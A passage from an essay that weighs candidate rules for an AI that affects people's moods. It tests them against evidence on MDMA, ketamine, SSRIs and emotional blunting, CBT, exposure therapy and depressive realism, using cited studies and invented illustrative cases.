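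The FDA also doubted that the benefit lasted. The main results were measured eight weeks after the last dose, and only some participants returned for the longer follow-up, a single visit six months to two years later. Many of them had tried other treatments in the meantime. About 40 percent of the participants had taken MDMA before, roughly twice the rate among Americans with serious mental illness, which made them more likely to recognize the drug and to hope for good results. The agency suggested giving the comparison group a low dose of MDMA.

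Lykos answered that functional unblinding was very unlikely to explain the effect, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA therapy, asks for another Phase III trial*. Lykos could hardly have been sure of this without a comparison group that felt something similar. In Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval*, the lawyers Prachi Mehta and Melissa Wasserman argue that the application failed because of poor trial design, and that nothing about psychedelics makes approval impossible.

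In the summer of 2026 the company, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, applied again without running another large trial. Rick Doblin, who founded the nonprofit that paid for the original research, concedes in a statement from MAPS (2026) that the trials were partly unblinded and did not collect data on welcome side effects, though he thinks the data are valid. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA's final guidance on psychedelic trials, issued that July, advises testing whether such a drug still works at 12 weeks and then following patients longer to catch relapses. Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reports that in early November the FDA was still reviewing the MDMA application, alongside one for psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms.

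### Signs of treatment

The FDA records euphoria and then judges the treatment on other grounds. An AI could do the same, and the drugs above suggest four such grounds.

The simplest test is whether the benefit outlasts the drug's immediate effects. Ketamine's benefit, if real, outlasts them by days, and MDMA's may last for weeks. Amphetamine's improvement in mood mostly ends when the dose wears off. An AI could check this by asking about mood after the drug has left the body and any low that follows has passed. But lithium has to stay in the blood to prevent episodes, and Mayberg's first patient lost her sudden calm when the electrical stimulation stopped. A rule that required a lasting benefit would exclude much ordinary long-term treatment.

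Rising doses are the traditional warning sign of addiction. After the actor Matthew Perry died in 2023 from the effects of ketamine, Anne Milgram, the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, said that he had become addicted while a clinic was treating him for depression and anxiety, and that he found other suppliers when its doctors refused to increase his dose. Heavy ketamine use can also damage the bladder. In KARMA-Dep 2, urinary symptoms did not increase and scores for possible withdrawal symptoms fell. But the researchers fixed the dose and the number of infusions, so the trial can't show how much ketamine patients would have taken if left to choose.

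An AI that controlled the supply could check the dose exactly, but it would not see what the person bought elsewhere. Some patients also need more of a drug for innocent reasons, such as worsening cancer pain. A pleasure electrode could satisfy a ban on rising doses, because Olds's rats kept pressing a lever at the same rate for a day without needing more current.

Renewed interest in other things is better evidence. Depression takes away the wish to see friends or cook a decent meal, and a treatment that works should bring it back. The woman with the thalamic electrode lost interest in everything except the stimulation, so this test would have detected the problem. Stimulants and mania also make many things seem fascinating, so the AI should look for renewed interest on days when the drug isn't acting. It could ask the person, or a relative, what they did last week. Questionnaires about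 enjoyment are easier to use but less reliable, because someone in an artificially good mood may say they enjoy everything. Checking what people actually do would require close surveillance, which many patients would reasonably refuse.

Motive is the hardest to check. If a version of the drug worked equally well without the high, an AI could offer patients the choice, and a patient who refused that version would probably be seeking the high. Until such a version exists, the AI could track when patients ask for the drug, since those who want relief are more likely to ask when symptoms return than when the elation fades. But people often want both, and a patient who has learned that reporting despair brings another dose has a reason to report it. Wanting the altered state isn't necessarily suspicious either, if a patient believes that MDMA's warmth allowed them to speak about an assault.

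Together, these signs identify a strong electrode that takes over a person's life, but they are much less useful for identifying a mild current that keeps a healthy person slightly euphoric. The euphoria would end when someone switched off the current, but a depressed patient's relief can also end when DBS is switched off. Neither person would need a rising dose, and both might work, see friends and care about them. An AI could distinguish them by the patient's loss of interest in life before treatment, but it would then again be asking who is ill.

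## SSRIs and emotional blunting

The fourth candidate rule requires an AI to keep people's feelings responsive to events, so that good news still pleases them and bad news still hurts. An AI can follow this rule without diagnosing anyone or setting a maximum level of happiness.

SSRIs are a difficult case for this rule because many people who take them report feeling all emotions less strongly, which doctors call emotional blunting. The table gives invented mood ratings out of 10 for one man in five conditions.

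| Condition | Ordinary day | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Depressed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| On an SSRI, with blunting | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Electrode at full strength | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mild constant current | 7 | 9 | 4 |

The full-strength electrode fails because no news changes how he feels. The mild current passes because it only adds a point to how he feels about everything. On the SSRI, he responds less to news than he did when he was well, but good news pleases him again, unlike when he was depressed. Whether the SSRI passes therefore depends on whether the rule's baseline is his depressed self or his healthy self, and on how much loss of response the rule allows.

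### How well SSRIs work

*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018), the largest comparison of antidepressants, pooled 522 trials with 116,477 participants. It is a network meta-analysis, which combines trials of drugs against placebo with trials of drugs against each other, so it can compare two drugs that nobody has tested side by side. All 21 drugs, including the SSRIs, did better than placebo. The overall effect size was 0.30, which means about 62 percent of patients on a drug did better than the average patient on placebo. The typical trial lasted eight weeks. Drug companies funded 78 percent of the trials, and Cipriani's team rated only 18 percent as having a low risk of bias.

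Other researchers judged similar results less favorably. Munkholm, Paludan-Müller and Boesen (2019), in *Considering the methodological limitations in the evidence base of antidepressants for depression*, reanalyzed the same trials and found an average advantage of 1.97 points on the 52-point Hamilton scale. They concluded that it was unclear whether antidepressants work better than placebo. Hengartner, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale*, put the advantage at 2.07 Hamilton points and compared it with the 7 points that correspond to what clinicians rate as minimal improvement.

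That comparison is harsher than it looks, because seven points is how much one patient must change for a clinician to notice, while two points is an average difference between groups. That average may combine people who gained a lot with people who gained nothing. Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, examined the full range of outcomes in 57,313 severely depressed trial participants. Those on a drug did better at every point in the range, by 3 to 14 percent, though the result depends heavily on statistical assumptions. *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?* (2026) adds that small gains can matter a great deal in a recurring illness.

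SSRIs probably help with depression, modestly on average, though functional unblinding may explain some of their advantage over placebo. But most of the trials stopped after two months and measured symptoms of depression, so they are poor evidence of how years of treatment affect a person's other feelings.

### What patients describe

Price, Cole and Goodwin, at the University of Oxford, interviewed 38 people who blamed an SSRI for unwelcome changes in their emotions. All of them reported that painful feelings had become weaker or rarer, and almost all said the same about pleasant ones. The team sought out people with this complaint, so the study doesn't measure how common it is.

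*Quotations to support and illustrate the key themes* (2009), a supplement to the study, quotes participants directly. A man who had taken paroxetine for more than four years remembered that beautiful scenery used to move him deeply. A woman who could no longer cry easily wondered whether she had grieved enough for her father. Another woman knew what to say to a friend who had had a stroke but felt strangely little as she said it, and a third saw her debts growing but couldn't worry about them. One young man had begun to hurt himself to feel something, though he was also severely depressed, so the drug may not have been the cause.

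Most participants had welcomed the loss of painful feelings at some stage. One man compared depression to cycling over cobblestones and the drug to a cushion. Many noticed the drawbacks only as they recovered, when they could cope again but still felt flat.

*Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments* (Goodwin, Price and colleagues, 2017) surveyed patients online in Canada, the United States and Britain. Of 669 who were taking a single antidepressant and had at most mild depression, 46 percent reported blunting. Rates were similar for most drugs, except bupropion, which does not act on serotonin, at 33 percent, and duloxetine, at 75 percent, but fewer than 50 people took each of these two. The survey asked about the "emotional effects of your antidepressant", which invited people to blame the drug. Two of the four researchers worked for a research institute of the drug company Servier.

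The patients with blunting disagreed about whether it was bad. Its effect on daily life was negative for 37 percent, positive for 38 percent, and in the middle for the rest. Those with more blunting rated it more negatively. In *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, De las Cuevas (2026) cites two larger surveys that found blunting in about 60 and 71 percent of respondents, but warns that people who feel harmed may be more likely to answer.

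### Blunting or leftover depression

Depression also dulls pleasure and interest, so a patient who feels flat may not have recovered. In Goodwin and colleagues' survey, people with more depressive symptoms had higher blunting scores. Patients with few depressive symptoms still averaged 35 on the blunting questionnaire, compared with 26 among people who had recovered and stopped their drugs. But only patients who had already reported blunting filled in the questionnaire, whereas everyone in the recovered group did. This selection would have biased the comparison toward a difference even if the drugs did nothing.

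De las Cuevas lists signs that help to separate emotional blunting from leftover depression. Leftover depression is usually painful, with weak pleasure but persistent sadness, while blunting weakens both feelings. Blunting often begins after a patient starts a drug or raises the dose. It may ease when the dose is lowered, whereas leftover depression may get worse. A doctor who mistakes blunting for depression may raise the dose and make the flatness worse, and an AI told to lower a depression score could make the same mistake.

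Questionnaires do not settle whether emotional blunting comes from the drug or from depression. *Emotional Blunting in Depression in the PREDDICT Clinical Trial* (2024) reports that the developers of the blunting questionnaire suspected that feeling detached from other people was a sign of the drug's effect. In the 2017 survey, however, detachment was mostly associated with depression.

Goodwin and colleagues proposed giving antidepressants to healthy volunteers, so that symptoms of depression could not be confused with the drug's effects. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study in Copenhagen, reported in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*. They gave 66 volunteers either the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for about 26 days, without telling them which, and then tested them on a large set of tasks.

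In one task, participants repeatedly chose between options and learned from feedback which one usually won. The feedback was sometimes misleading, and at some point the winning option changed. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices. Leaving aside people's tendency to repeat their last choice, the model for two options A and B is:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (V_A − V_B)))

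V_A and V_B are the values a person has learned to expect from options A and B, and s is their reinforcement sensitivity, or how strongly those values affect their choices. Suppose someone has learned that A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.2. They choose A about 95 percent of the time if s is 5, but only about 77 percent of the time if s is 2, even though the learned values are the same.

Reinforcement sensitivity was lower on escitalopram. People on the drug learned from wins and losses about as fast as the others, but what they had learned guided their choices less. The result was similar in a second task, in which participants made two choices in a row to reach a reward. The escitalopram group was less likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward. Attention, memory and most other abilities did not differ between the groups.

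This is the best evidence that an SSRI can weaken responses to events in people who aren't ill, but it doesn't measure feelings. The model has one sensitivity for both reward and punishment, so it can't show whether the drug weakened responses to reward, punishment or both. The groups didn't differ on simpler scores from the first task, such as the number of errors, and the only difference on the questionnaires was that the drug group reported more trouble reaching orgasm. Blinding also partly failed, since 53 percent of the drug group guessed they were on escitalopram, compared with 16 percent of the placebo group. Langley and colleagues conclude only that the result may reflect blunting.

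*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025) found that the drug reduced learning from punishment in 64 healthy volunteers. The volunteers appear to come from the same trial as the first task, so the result is not independent confirmation. It also differs from the first task, where the speed of learning from punishment was unchanged. The drug and depression probably each cause some blunting, but nobody can yet tell how much of a given patient's blunting comes from each.

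### After the drug stops

For many people, feelings return when they stop taking SSRIs. Participants in *The lived experience of withdrawal from Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor (SSRI) antidepressants* (2024) found the returning emotions hard to manage but were glad to have them.

Others report that the blunting continues after they stop the drug. In *Important adverse events to be evaluated in antidepressant trials and meta-analyses* (2022), emotional numbing was the side effect respondents most often added to the researchers' list, and some wrote that it had outlasted treatment. One of the Oxford participants felt she had not fully cared about anything since first stopping fluoxetine ten years earlier. She was depressed again when she said this, so her case can't show that the drug was responsible. Researchers would need to follow people for years, before, during and after treatment,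 to find out how often this happens. Until they do, an AI could not promise a patient that blunting is reversible.

### Choosing to feel less

Two women in the Oxford interviews show why the same emotional flatness can be acceptable in one life and troubling in another. The first, who was over 65, had a daughter going through a long and very difficult time. She knew that she cared less than she used to, and she said that she could not have coped otherwise. She was certain that sertraline helped her keep her distance.

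The second took citalopram to prevent another depression. She noticed only after she stopped taking it that she had "skated over so much in life". Her husband had noticed earlier, because she would say with no excitement in her voice that she was looking forward to something. While she was on the drug, she might have reported on a questionnaire that she was content.

The first woman's choice deserves respect, and a rule that overrode it would force her to suffer over her daughter's troubles. The second woman hadn't made a comparable choice, because she didn't know what she was losing. An AI can't detect such a loss by asking a patient whether she is satisfied. It could ask her before treatment what she would hate to stop feeling, and later ask her about those things or, if she agrees, ask her husband.

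A patient's blunting also affects people who never chose it, such as their children. One mother reacted more slowly than usual when her daughter hurt herself. But another became less irritable on her antidepressant and described her relationship with her son during that time as wonderful.

### Authenticity

Some patients feel that an SSRI made them themselves again, and Kramer's patient Tess felt that she was no longer herself without it. Others feel less like themselves on the drug. The man who missed being moved by scenery said that his personality seemed to have been "shifted sideways".

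The American bioethicist Carl Elliott worries that a drug might give someone a better personality that isn't theirs. In *Pursued by Happiness and Beaten Senseless* (2000), he imagines an accountant in an Illinois suburb who finds his comfortable life empty. Elliott thinks this alienation may be a fitting response to the accountant's life, and that a psychiatrist who treats it as a symptom misses what is wrong.

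The philosopher David DeGrazia disagrees in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000). He argues that people partly create themselves. A woman who takes Prozac to become more confident is pursuing her own project, and the result is authentic if it reflects her values and she chose it freely. On this view, the accountant may also take the drug if he has thought honestly about what he wants.

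Patients' reports can't decide between these views, because the drug might change whether patients feel like themselves. *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs frequently used in the treatment* (2016) suggests that some of the changes in Kramer's patients were hypomania and others blunting. An AI that had to protect a person's true self would first have to identify it. The responsiveness rule doesn't require this, and it preserves the practical part of Elliott's worry. The accountant can learn something about his life from his unhappiness, so the rule requires that he still be able to feel it. DeGrazia could accept this too, since people who can't feel what is wrong with their lives are less able to choose better ones.

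### A limit and a reason to adjust

A rule that forbids any weakening of any feeling fails the two-sided test. It would forbid SSRIs for roughly half of the people who take them, and it would also forbid consolation, whose purpose is to make bad news hurt less.

A rule that allows for degrees can permit them. During a depression, it is fair to compare how the person feels on the drug with how they felt when ill. A drug that lets someone respond to good news again has restored a response, even if it also dulls their response to bad news. After recovery, the better comparison is with how the person felt when well, which is also when many of the Oxford participants stopped welcoming the flatness. Someone like Tess, who has never been well for long, can't make that comparison, but can still compare a higher dose with a lower one.

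The rule should also require, at a minimum, that a person still feels alarm at danger to themselves or their child. An AI should act when a patient no longer does, even if the patient is content. Above that minimum, blunting is a reason to offer a change, not to forbid the drug. The patient might lower the dose, switch drugs or plan to stop, and the first woman would be free to decline all three.

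The evidence for these changes is thin. MDedge describes a study in which 143 patients with blunting switched to another antidepressant, vortioxetine, and half then reported no blunting. Everyone knew what they were taking, so hope and the passage of time may explain part of the improvement. Stopping an antidepressant can cause withdrawal symptoms and let depression return.

For people like the second woman, an occasional trial of a lower dose may be the only way to discover what they are missing. An AI that cared only about contentment would never suggest a trial, because the woman had no complaint.

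## Cognitive behavioral therapy and change through reasons

Adjusting the dose of an SSRI changes how a person feels without giving them any reason to feel that way. Many people would trust the change more if it came from thinking something over. Under the fifth candidate rule, the AI may change how people feel only by giving them evidence and arguments that they can weigh for themselves. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) quotes a similar idea from moral philosophy, Ratoff's right to form attitudes "in light of overt reasons", meaning reasons the person is aware of.

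The rule forbids the pleasure electrode at any strength, because an electric current isn't evidence of anything. It is harder to say whether the rule permits accepted treatments. CBT should have the best chance of being permitted, since its patients spend much of their time examining evidence.

### A thought record

CBT for depression grew out of the work of the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck. In Beck's theory, which *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* summarizes, some people hold lasting, unhelpful beliefs about themselves, their world and their future. Stressful events activate these beliefs, which produce negative thoughts and the other symptoms of depression. Therapists call the thoughts automatic because they arrive without effort and feel like facts. The patient learns to notice such a thought, write it on a form called a thought record, and check whether it is true.

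Here is a record by an invented patient, Nadia, a 41-year-old primary school teacher with depression.

| Step | What Nadia writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | Tuesday, 4 p.m. A father emails to complain that I marked his son's project unfairly. |
| Automatic thought | I'm a bad teacher and everyone is starting to notice. (Belief: 90%) |
| Feelings | Sadness 80 out of 100, anxiety 70 |
| Evidence for | I marked the project in a hurry. I snapped at the class last week. |
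| Evidence against | It's the only complaint this year. The principal asked me to train a new colleague. Most of the class can now do fractions, and at Christmas they couldn't. |
| Alternative thought | I marked one project carelessly and should look at it again. Most of my teaching goes well. (Belief: 70%) |
| Afterward | Belief in the automatic thought 45%, sadness 50, anxiety 45 |

The therapist mostly asks questions, such as what Nadia would tell a colleague who got the same email. Reassurance would be quicker, but Nadia could dismiss it as kindness. The evidence for the gloomy thought stays on the form, and some of it is true. Nadia did mark the project in a hurry, so she marks it again.

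Nadia still half believes that she is a bad teacher, so the therapist suggests a behavioral experiment, which tests a thought by acting on it. Nadia predicts an 80 percent chance that if the principal watches one of her lessons, the principal will say she is worried about Nadia's teaching. Nadia and the therapist agree in advance on what would count as worry. The principal comes, suggests giving the quieter children longer to answer, and asks whether the new colleague could watch the next lesson. Nadia's belief that she is a bad teacher falls to 20 percent. If the principal had been worried, the therapist would have had to help Nadia with her teaching instead.

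An AI could do all of this under the rule, and some chatbots already try to. Whether the alternative thoughts patients arrive at are usually true is a separate question.

### Direct and indirect influence

The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel distinguish indirect from direct influences to explain what is special about this route into the mind. As Ligthart reports, they call an influence indirect if it reaches a person through the senses and passes through the person's psychology, as conversation does. A direct influence, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by another route and works as a chemical or physical reaction. People can question what they hear before it changes them, which they can't do with a current. Subliminal messages lie in between because they come through the senses but give people no chance to object.

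An influence can be indirect and still involve no reasons. *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?* mentions the philosopher Thomas Douglas's example of a color that reduces aggressive impulses in people who see it, through a process they are unaware of. An AI that repainted an angry man's kitchen in that color would calm him without giving him any reason to be calm. The reasons rule would forbid this, though a ban on direct influence would allow it.

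The objection to direct influence doesn't depend on harm. Ligthart discusses someone secretly sending small currents into people's brains to make them happier. This looks like a clear violation, though it might do them no harm. Hearing from a loved one that you are a disappointment can be devastating, yet few people think the law should protect you from that.

Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, argue that the important difference is between treatments that need the patient's effort and treatments that work on a passive patient. They are writing about attempts to make people behave more morally, but they apply the argument to treatment in general. A woman who has CBT for her temper may be glad to stay out of trouble, or she may miss being spontaneous. Because she changes gradually and through her own work, she has time to keep some of the changes, reject others or quit.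 Deep brain stimulation for a tremor stops the shaking without any effort from the patient, who therefore has less opportunity to reconsider the changes.

Cases of hypomania after DBS suggest that brain stimulation can also impair the judgment a patient would need to object. Focquaert and Schermer describe a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric and spent his savings. While the stimulator was on, he denied that his personality had changed. When it was off, his movement symptoms returned and he admitted that his judgment had been impaired. Focquaert and Schermer recommend warning patients that other people may notice changes the patients miss, and counseling patients afterward so that they can decide which changes to accept.

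### The parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy denies that it matters in itself whether a mind is changed from inside the head or from outside. Under his parity principle, unless someone can point to an ethically relevant difference between the two, "we ought to treat them on a par".

Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, supports the principle with the claim that a person's mental states can extend beyond the skull. On this view, a man with a failing memory who writes everything in a notebook keeps part of his memory there. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

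- The mind includes some things outside the head.
- Changing those things therefore changes the mind, just as changing the brain does.
- So an intervention can't be worse merely because it happens inside the head.

The claim that a notebook can be part of a mind is the easiest part of the argument to reject, since the notebook may just be a tool that the mind uses. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of Levy's principle that depends on this claim. But the conclusion is plausible even without it, because it would be odd for the ethics of a change to depend on whether it starts inside or outside the skull. Critics of direct intervention still have to say what goes wrong when a change starts inside the head.

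Bublitz and Merkel answer that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, so the person has less control over the resulting states, and those states reflect less of who the person is. This is Levy's account of their argument in *Cognitive Enhancement*, a lecture that defends the principle against them.

Levy replies that indirect influences often bypass those capacities too, and that they cause far more injustice and harm overall. He is right about advertising and propaganda. But this only shows that Bublitz and Merkel drew the line in the wrong place. The reasons rule groups subliminal advertisements with the electrode, so Levy's examples don't count against it.

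The claim about control is also weaker than it looks. People do not choose most of their thoughts, and Nadia did not choose hers when she read the email. A patient who notices what a pill does and can stop taking it has more control over the pill than most adults had over their upbringing. The Parkinson's patient had much less control because he couldn't see what had happened to him. Control therefore varies from case to case, whether the cause of a change is inside or outside the person.

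Drugs don't always make people less themselves, either. Kramer's patient Tess felt less like herself when she came off Prozac. *Losing Meaning* raises a subtler worry, that people who change through a direct intervention may come to see their feelings as chemistry and no longer as responses to their situation. That would be a loss, but Levy could accept this worry because it concerns how the person ends up, and he thinks the effect on the person is what matters.

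The best defense of change through reasons is that it can fail when the facts don't support it. If Nadia had been a bad teacher, an honest thought record and the principal's visit would have shown it, whereas a drug that lifted her mood would have done so however well she taught. A supporter of parity could reply that the drug should also be judged by whether Nadia could still find out that she was a bad teacher while taking it.

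### What makes CBT work

The reasons rule allows CBT only to the extent that reasons change the patient. The treatment as a whole clearly helps. *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment* (2023) pooled 409 trials of CBT for depression with 52,702 patients. The effect size was 0.79 compared with usual care, a waiting list or similar conditions, so about 79 percent of CBT patients did better than the average patient in the comparison group. Some of that advantage comes from comparisons with waiting lists, which make any therapy look more effective.

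CBT and antidepressants worked about equally well in the short term. After 6 to 12 months CBT was ahead by an effect size of 0.34, though few trials followed patients that long and the difference disappeared in some of the analyses. One likely reason for the difference is that people who stop taking a drug lose its effect, while people who finish CBT keep what they learned, though that might be a habit rather than a better argument.

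In 1996 the American psychologist Neil Jacobson and his colleagues tested which parts of CBT were needed to treat depression. One group of patients received only behavioral activation, in which people plan and do more of the activities that lift their mood. A second group also learned to challenge automatic thoughts, and a third received the full treatment, which works on underlying beliefs as well. The patients who received only behavioral activation did about as well as those who received the full treatment. Their negative thinking improved just as much, even though their therapists had not challenged it.

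*Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation for adults* points out that Jacobson's study was too small to detect a modest difference. A later trial that was large enough found that behavioral activation was not meaningfully worse than cognitive therapy. A study of internet-based CBT suggested that the behavioral part helped and the cognitive part did not.

Other evidence is more favorable to the thought record. In a Japanese trial, *Personalised & optimised therapy (POT) algorithm using five cognitive and behavioural skills* (2025), 4,469 adults with mild symptoms of depression used a smartphone program for six weeks. Each received one of nine CBT skills or combinations of skills, or general health information. All nine CBT options worked, so challenging thoughts probably helps, at least when symptoms are mild, but it isn't necessary for recovery.

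If CBT works by giving patients reasons to change their beliefs, their thoughts should change before their mood does. This is hard to test because a better mood also makes people think less negatively, and patients who recover on antidepressants have fewer negative thoughts too. In 1999 the psychologists Tony Tang and Robert DeRubeis found that CBT patients who improved suddenly between two sessions had tended to change their minds about something important in the session just before. This order fits Beck's theory, but patients also improve suddenly in treatments that don't challenge their thoughts, so the change of mind may not have caused the improvement.

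Beck's followers disagree about what CBT changes. It might permanently alter the underlying beliefs, deactivate them until the next crisis, or leave them in place and teach patients to answer them. Only the first would be a lasting change in what Nadia believes about herself.

Company and support probably contribute as well. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological treatment of depression*, list the average effect of each kind of therapy against comparison groups:

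| Therapy | Number of comparisons | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral activation | 21 | 1.05 |
| CBT | 205 | 0.73 |
| Supportive counseling | 19 | 0.58 |

Supportive counseling, in which the therapist listens and encourages but teaches no techniques, still has a moderate effect. The figures come from different trials, so they can't show that behavioral activation is better than CBT. When Cuijpers and colleagues analyzed 331 trials together, the only clear difference was that counseling did somewhat worse than the other therapies. This difference may be misleading, because researchers often use counseling as the comparison treatment and may not deliver it well.

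The amount of contact seems to matter more than the kind of therapy. Compared with usual care, individual therapy had an effect size of 0.52, and guided self-help, in which patients work through a program with some support, had an effect size of 0.56. Unguided self-help had an effect size of only 0.14. A supporter might keep people going with the exercises, or feeling that someone cares might itself help.

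Nobody has measured well how much patients improve because they expect to, since therapy has no convincing placebo. But hope can be based on good evidence, as when a patient is hopeful because CBT has helped many people like her. Similarly, a person who thinks nobody could care about her gets evidence against that belief when a therapist does. The rule would be unreasonable if it forbade an AI from encouraging people in these ways.

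CBT therefore works through a mixture of argument, activity, company and hope, and no trial has established how much each contributes. An inspector enforcing a strict version of the rule could approve the thought record but couldn't tell whether it made Nadia better.

### Exposure therapy

Exposure therapy is the clearest case of an accepted talking treatment that does not depend on argument. A man who is terrified of dogs usually knows that his neighbor's old spaniel won't hurt him. He and the therapist list situations from least to most frightening, perhaps from looking at a photograph of a dog to letting the spaniel lie against his leg. Starting with the least frightening, he stays in each situation long enough to find that nothing terrible happens, and repeats it until his fear weakens. By the end he is far less afraid of spaniels, though his opinion of them is much the same. Rats lose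 a learned fear in a similar way, by repeatedly meeting the thing they fear without being hurt.

*Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults*, a 2025 analysis of 375 trials, reports effect sizes above 1.0 for CBT in specific phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), where exposure is a central technique. The effect size for bipolar disorder was only 0.31. Some of this difference arises because anxiety trials often use waiting lists as controls. The dropout rate was 8 percent for phobia patients and 24 percent for those with PTSD.

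It seems absurd that the strict reasons rule forbids exposure therapy. The obvious fix is to count experience as evidence, so that an hour with a harmless spaniel gives the man who fears dogs a reason to be less afraid. This describes Nadia's experiment well, because she didn't know what the principal would say, but it fits the man badly, since he already believed what the hour was supposed to teach him.

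Another way to repair the rule is to require only that the person have good reasons to begin treatment. The man has them, because he wants to visit his neighbor and exposure usually works. Behavioral activation would pass for the same reason. But this would make it a rule about consent, and it would permit SSRIs and also a pleasure electrode for any well-informed adult who asked for one.

The bioethicist Leon Kass takes a middle position. In a passage that *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* quotes, he says that people who improve through practice or training can understand how their efforts produce the result. They can see why facing frightening things can make them less afraid, whereas a drug changes them without their taking any part. A rule based on this distinction would permit exposure therapy and forbid the electrode, but it would also forbid lithium, because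 no patient can trace its effect in this way.

Training through experience can also take away a person's choices. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* discusses the Ludovico technique in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, an extreme form of aversion therapy. It makes a violent young man so nauseated whenever he intends to hurt someone that he can't do it. Exposure also trains a bodily reaction, but it gives the man with the phobia a choice he lacked, because he can now cross the road to his neighbor's house. The two treatments differ in whether the person can act on his own reasons afterward.

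### Protecting the ability to reason

A weaker rule would not require every change to come through reasons. It would only forbid an AI to leave a person less able to weigh reasons than if it had done nothing. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide this ability into recognizing reasons and acting on them, a distinction Focquaert and Schermer use in their account of moral behavior. A woman with an addiction recognizes a reason to stop when she sees that she is losing her family because of the drug. She shows some ability to act on reasons if she goes without it when its price rises.

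Drugs can improve a person's ability to consider reasons or to act on them. An antipsychotic may free someone from the conviction that his doctors are poisoning him, so that he can consider what they say. Focquaert and Schermer describe people who know right from wrong but are too impulsive or inattentive to act on it. They think restoring attention or reducing impulsiveness can make such people more responsive to moral reasons. Simply making a psychopath more fearful might improve his behavior without improving his understanding, and they call that behavior control.

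The same argument should apply to depression. A patient who can't concentrate long enough to fill out a thought record may need a drug before arguments can help her, and a strict reasons rule would deny her the drug. But in the 2023 analysis of trials, CBT combined with drugs worked better than drugs alone and no better than CBT alone, so the drugs did not noticeably help the average patient use CBT. However, the argument concerns people too ill to take part in CBT, and they seldom join trials of it.

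The table compares the strict rule with two others. One requires the patient's effort and is based on Focquaert and Schermer's distinction, and the other protects reasoning.

| Treatment or device | Only through reasons | Only with the person's effort | Never weaken reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought record | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Behavioral activation | Doubtful | Permits | Permits |
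| Exposure therapy | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| SSRIs | Forbids | Forbids | Usually permits |
| Lithium | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| DBS for depression | Forbids | Forbids | Usually permits |
| Pleasure electrode at full strength | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Mild constant current | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

The rule that protects reasoning fits ordinary medicine best, though it must exempt brief effects, or it would forbid anesthesia. Whether it allows SSRIs depends on the patient. The woman in the Oxford interviews who watched her debts grow without worrying recognized a reason to act, but that reason may have influenced her less than it should have. If she had stopped paying her bills, the rule would have required a change of treatment.

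To enforce the rule, an AI would again need more than people's own reports. It could check whether the way they handle money or an argument with their children matches what they said before treatment they would want. If they have a stimulator, it could also ask for the current to be turned off briefly, since the Parkinson's patient saw his problem while his was off.

The rule also needs an addition, because an AI can bypass someone's reasoning without damaging it. The man in the repainted kitchen can think as well as before, but he had no say in becoming calmer. A ban on covert influence would cover him and anyone given a current without their knowledge, but not a healthy adult who has heard the objections to a mild current, asks for it anyway, and keeps thinking clearly while it runs.

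## Comforting beliefs: depressive realism and psychedelic therapy

An AI that uses only words can still make people happier by telling them things that aren't true. It could assure a lonely man that his old friends speak of him fondly, and he might feel better for years. The sixth candidate rule forbids the AI from making anyone happier by leading them to believe something false or unsupported.

The rule would not prohibit a pleasure electrode, so it could only supplement other rules, and only if it permitted accepted treatments. CBT would violate it if depressed people saw the world accurately, since therapists would then be persuading them to believe illusions. Psilocybin treatment would violate it if patients recovered by acquiring unfounded convictions about the universe.

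### The button and the light

In 1979 the American psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested 288 students, half of them depressed according to a questionnaire. Each student sat in front of a button and a light. In every round the student chose whether to press, and then the light either came on or didn't. Afterward the student estimated how much control the button had given them. The true answer was:

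control = (share of presses followed by the light) − (share of non-presses followed by the light)

If the light comes on in 75 percent of rounds whether or not anyone presses the button, pressing gives no control over it. Students who weren't depressed often thought they had some control in these cases, especially when the light came on often or won them money. The depressed students were closer to the truth. Psychologists called the idea depressive realism, and it entered textbooks as a general claim that depressed people see things more clearly.

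Later work supports much less than that. *Moderately More Than You Wanted to Know: Depressive Realism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reviews the main replications. In a 1985 experiment, the pattern reversed when an observer sat in the room, and the depressed students thought they had more control than the other students did. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found a difference between depressed and other people of only 0.07 standard deviations, or 0.03 in studies with an objectively right answer.

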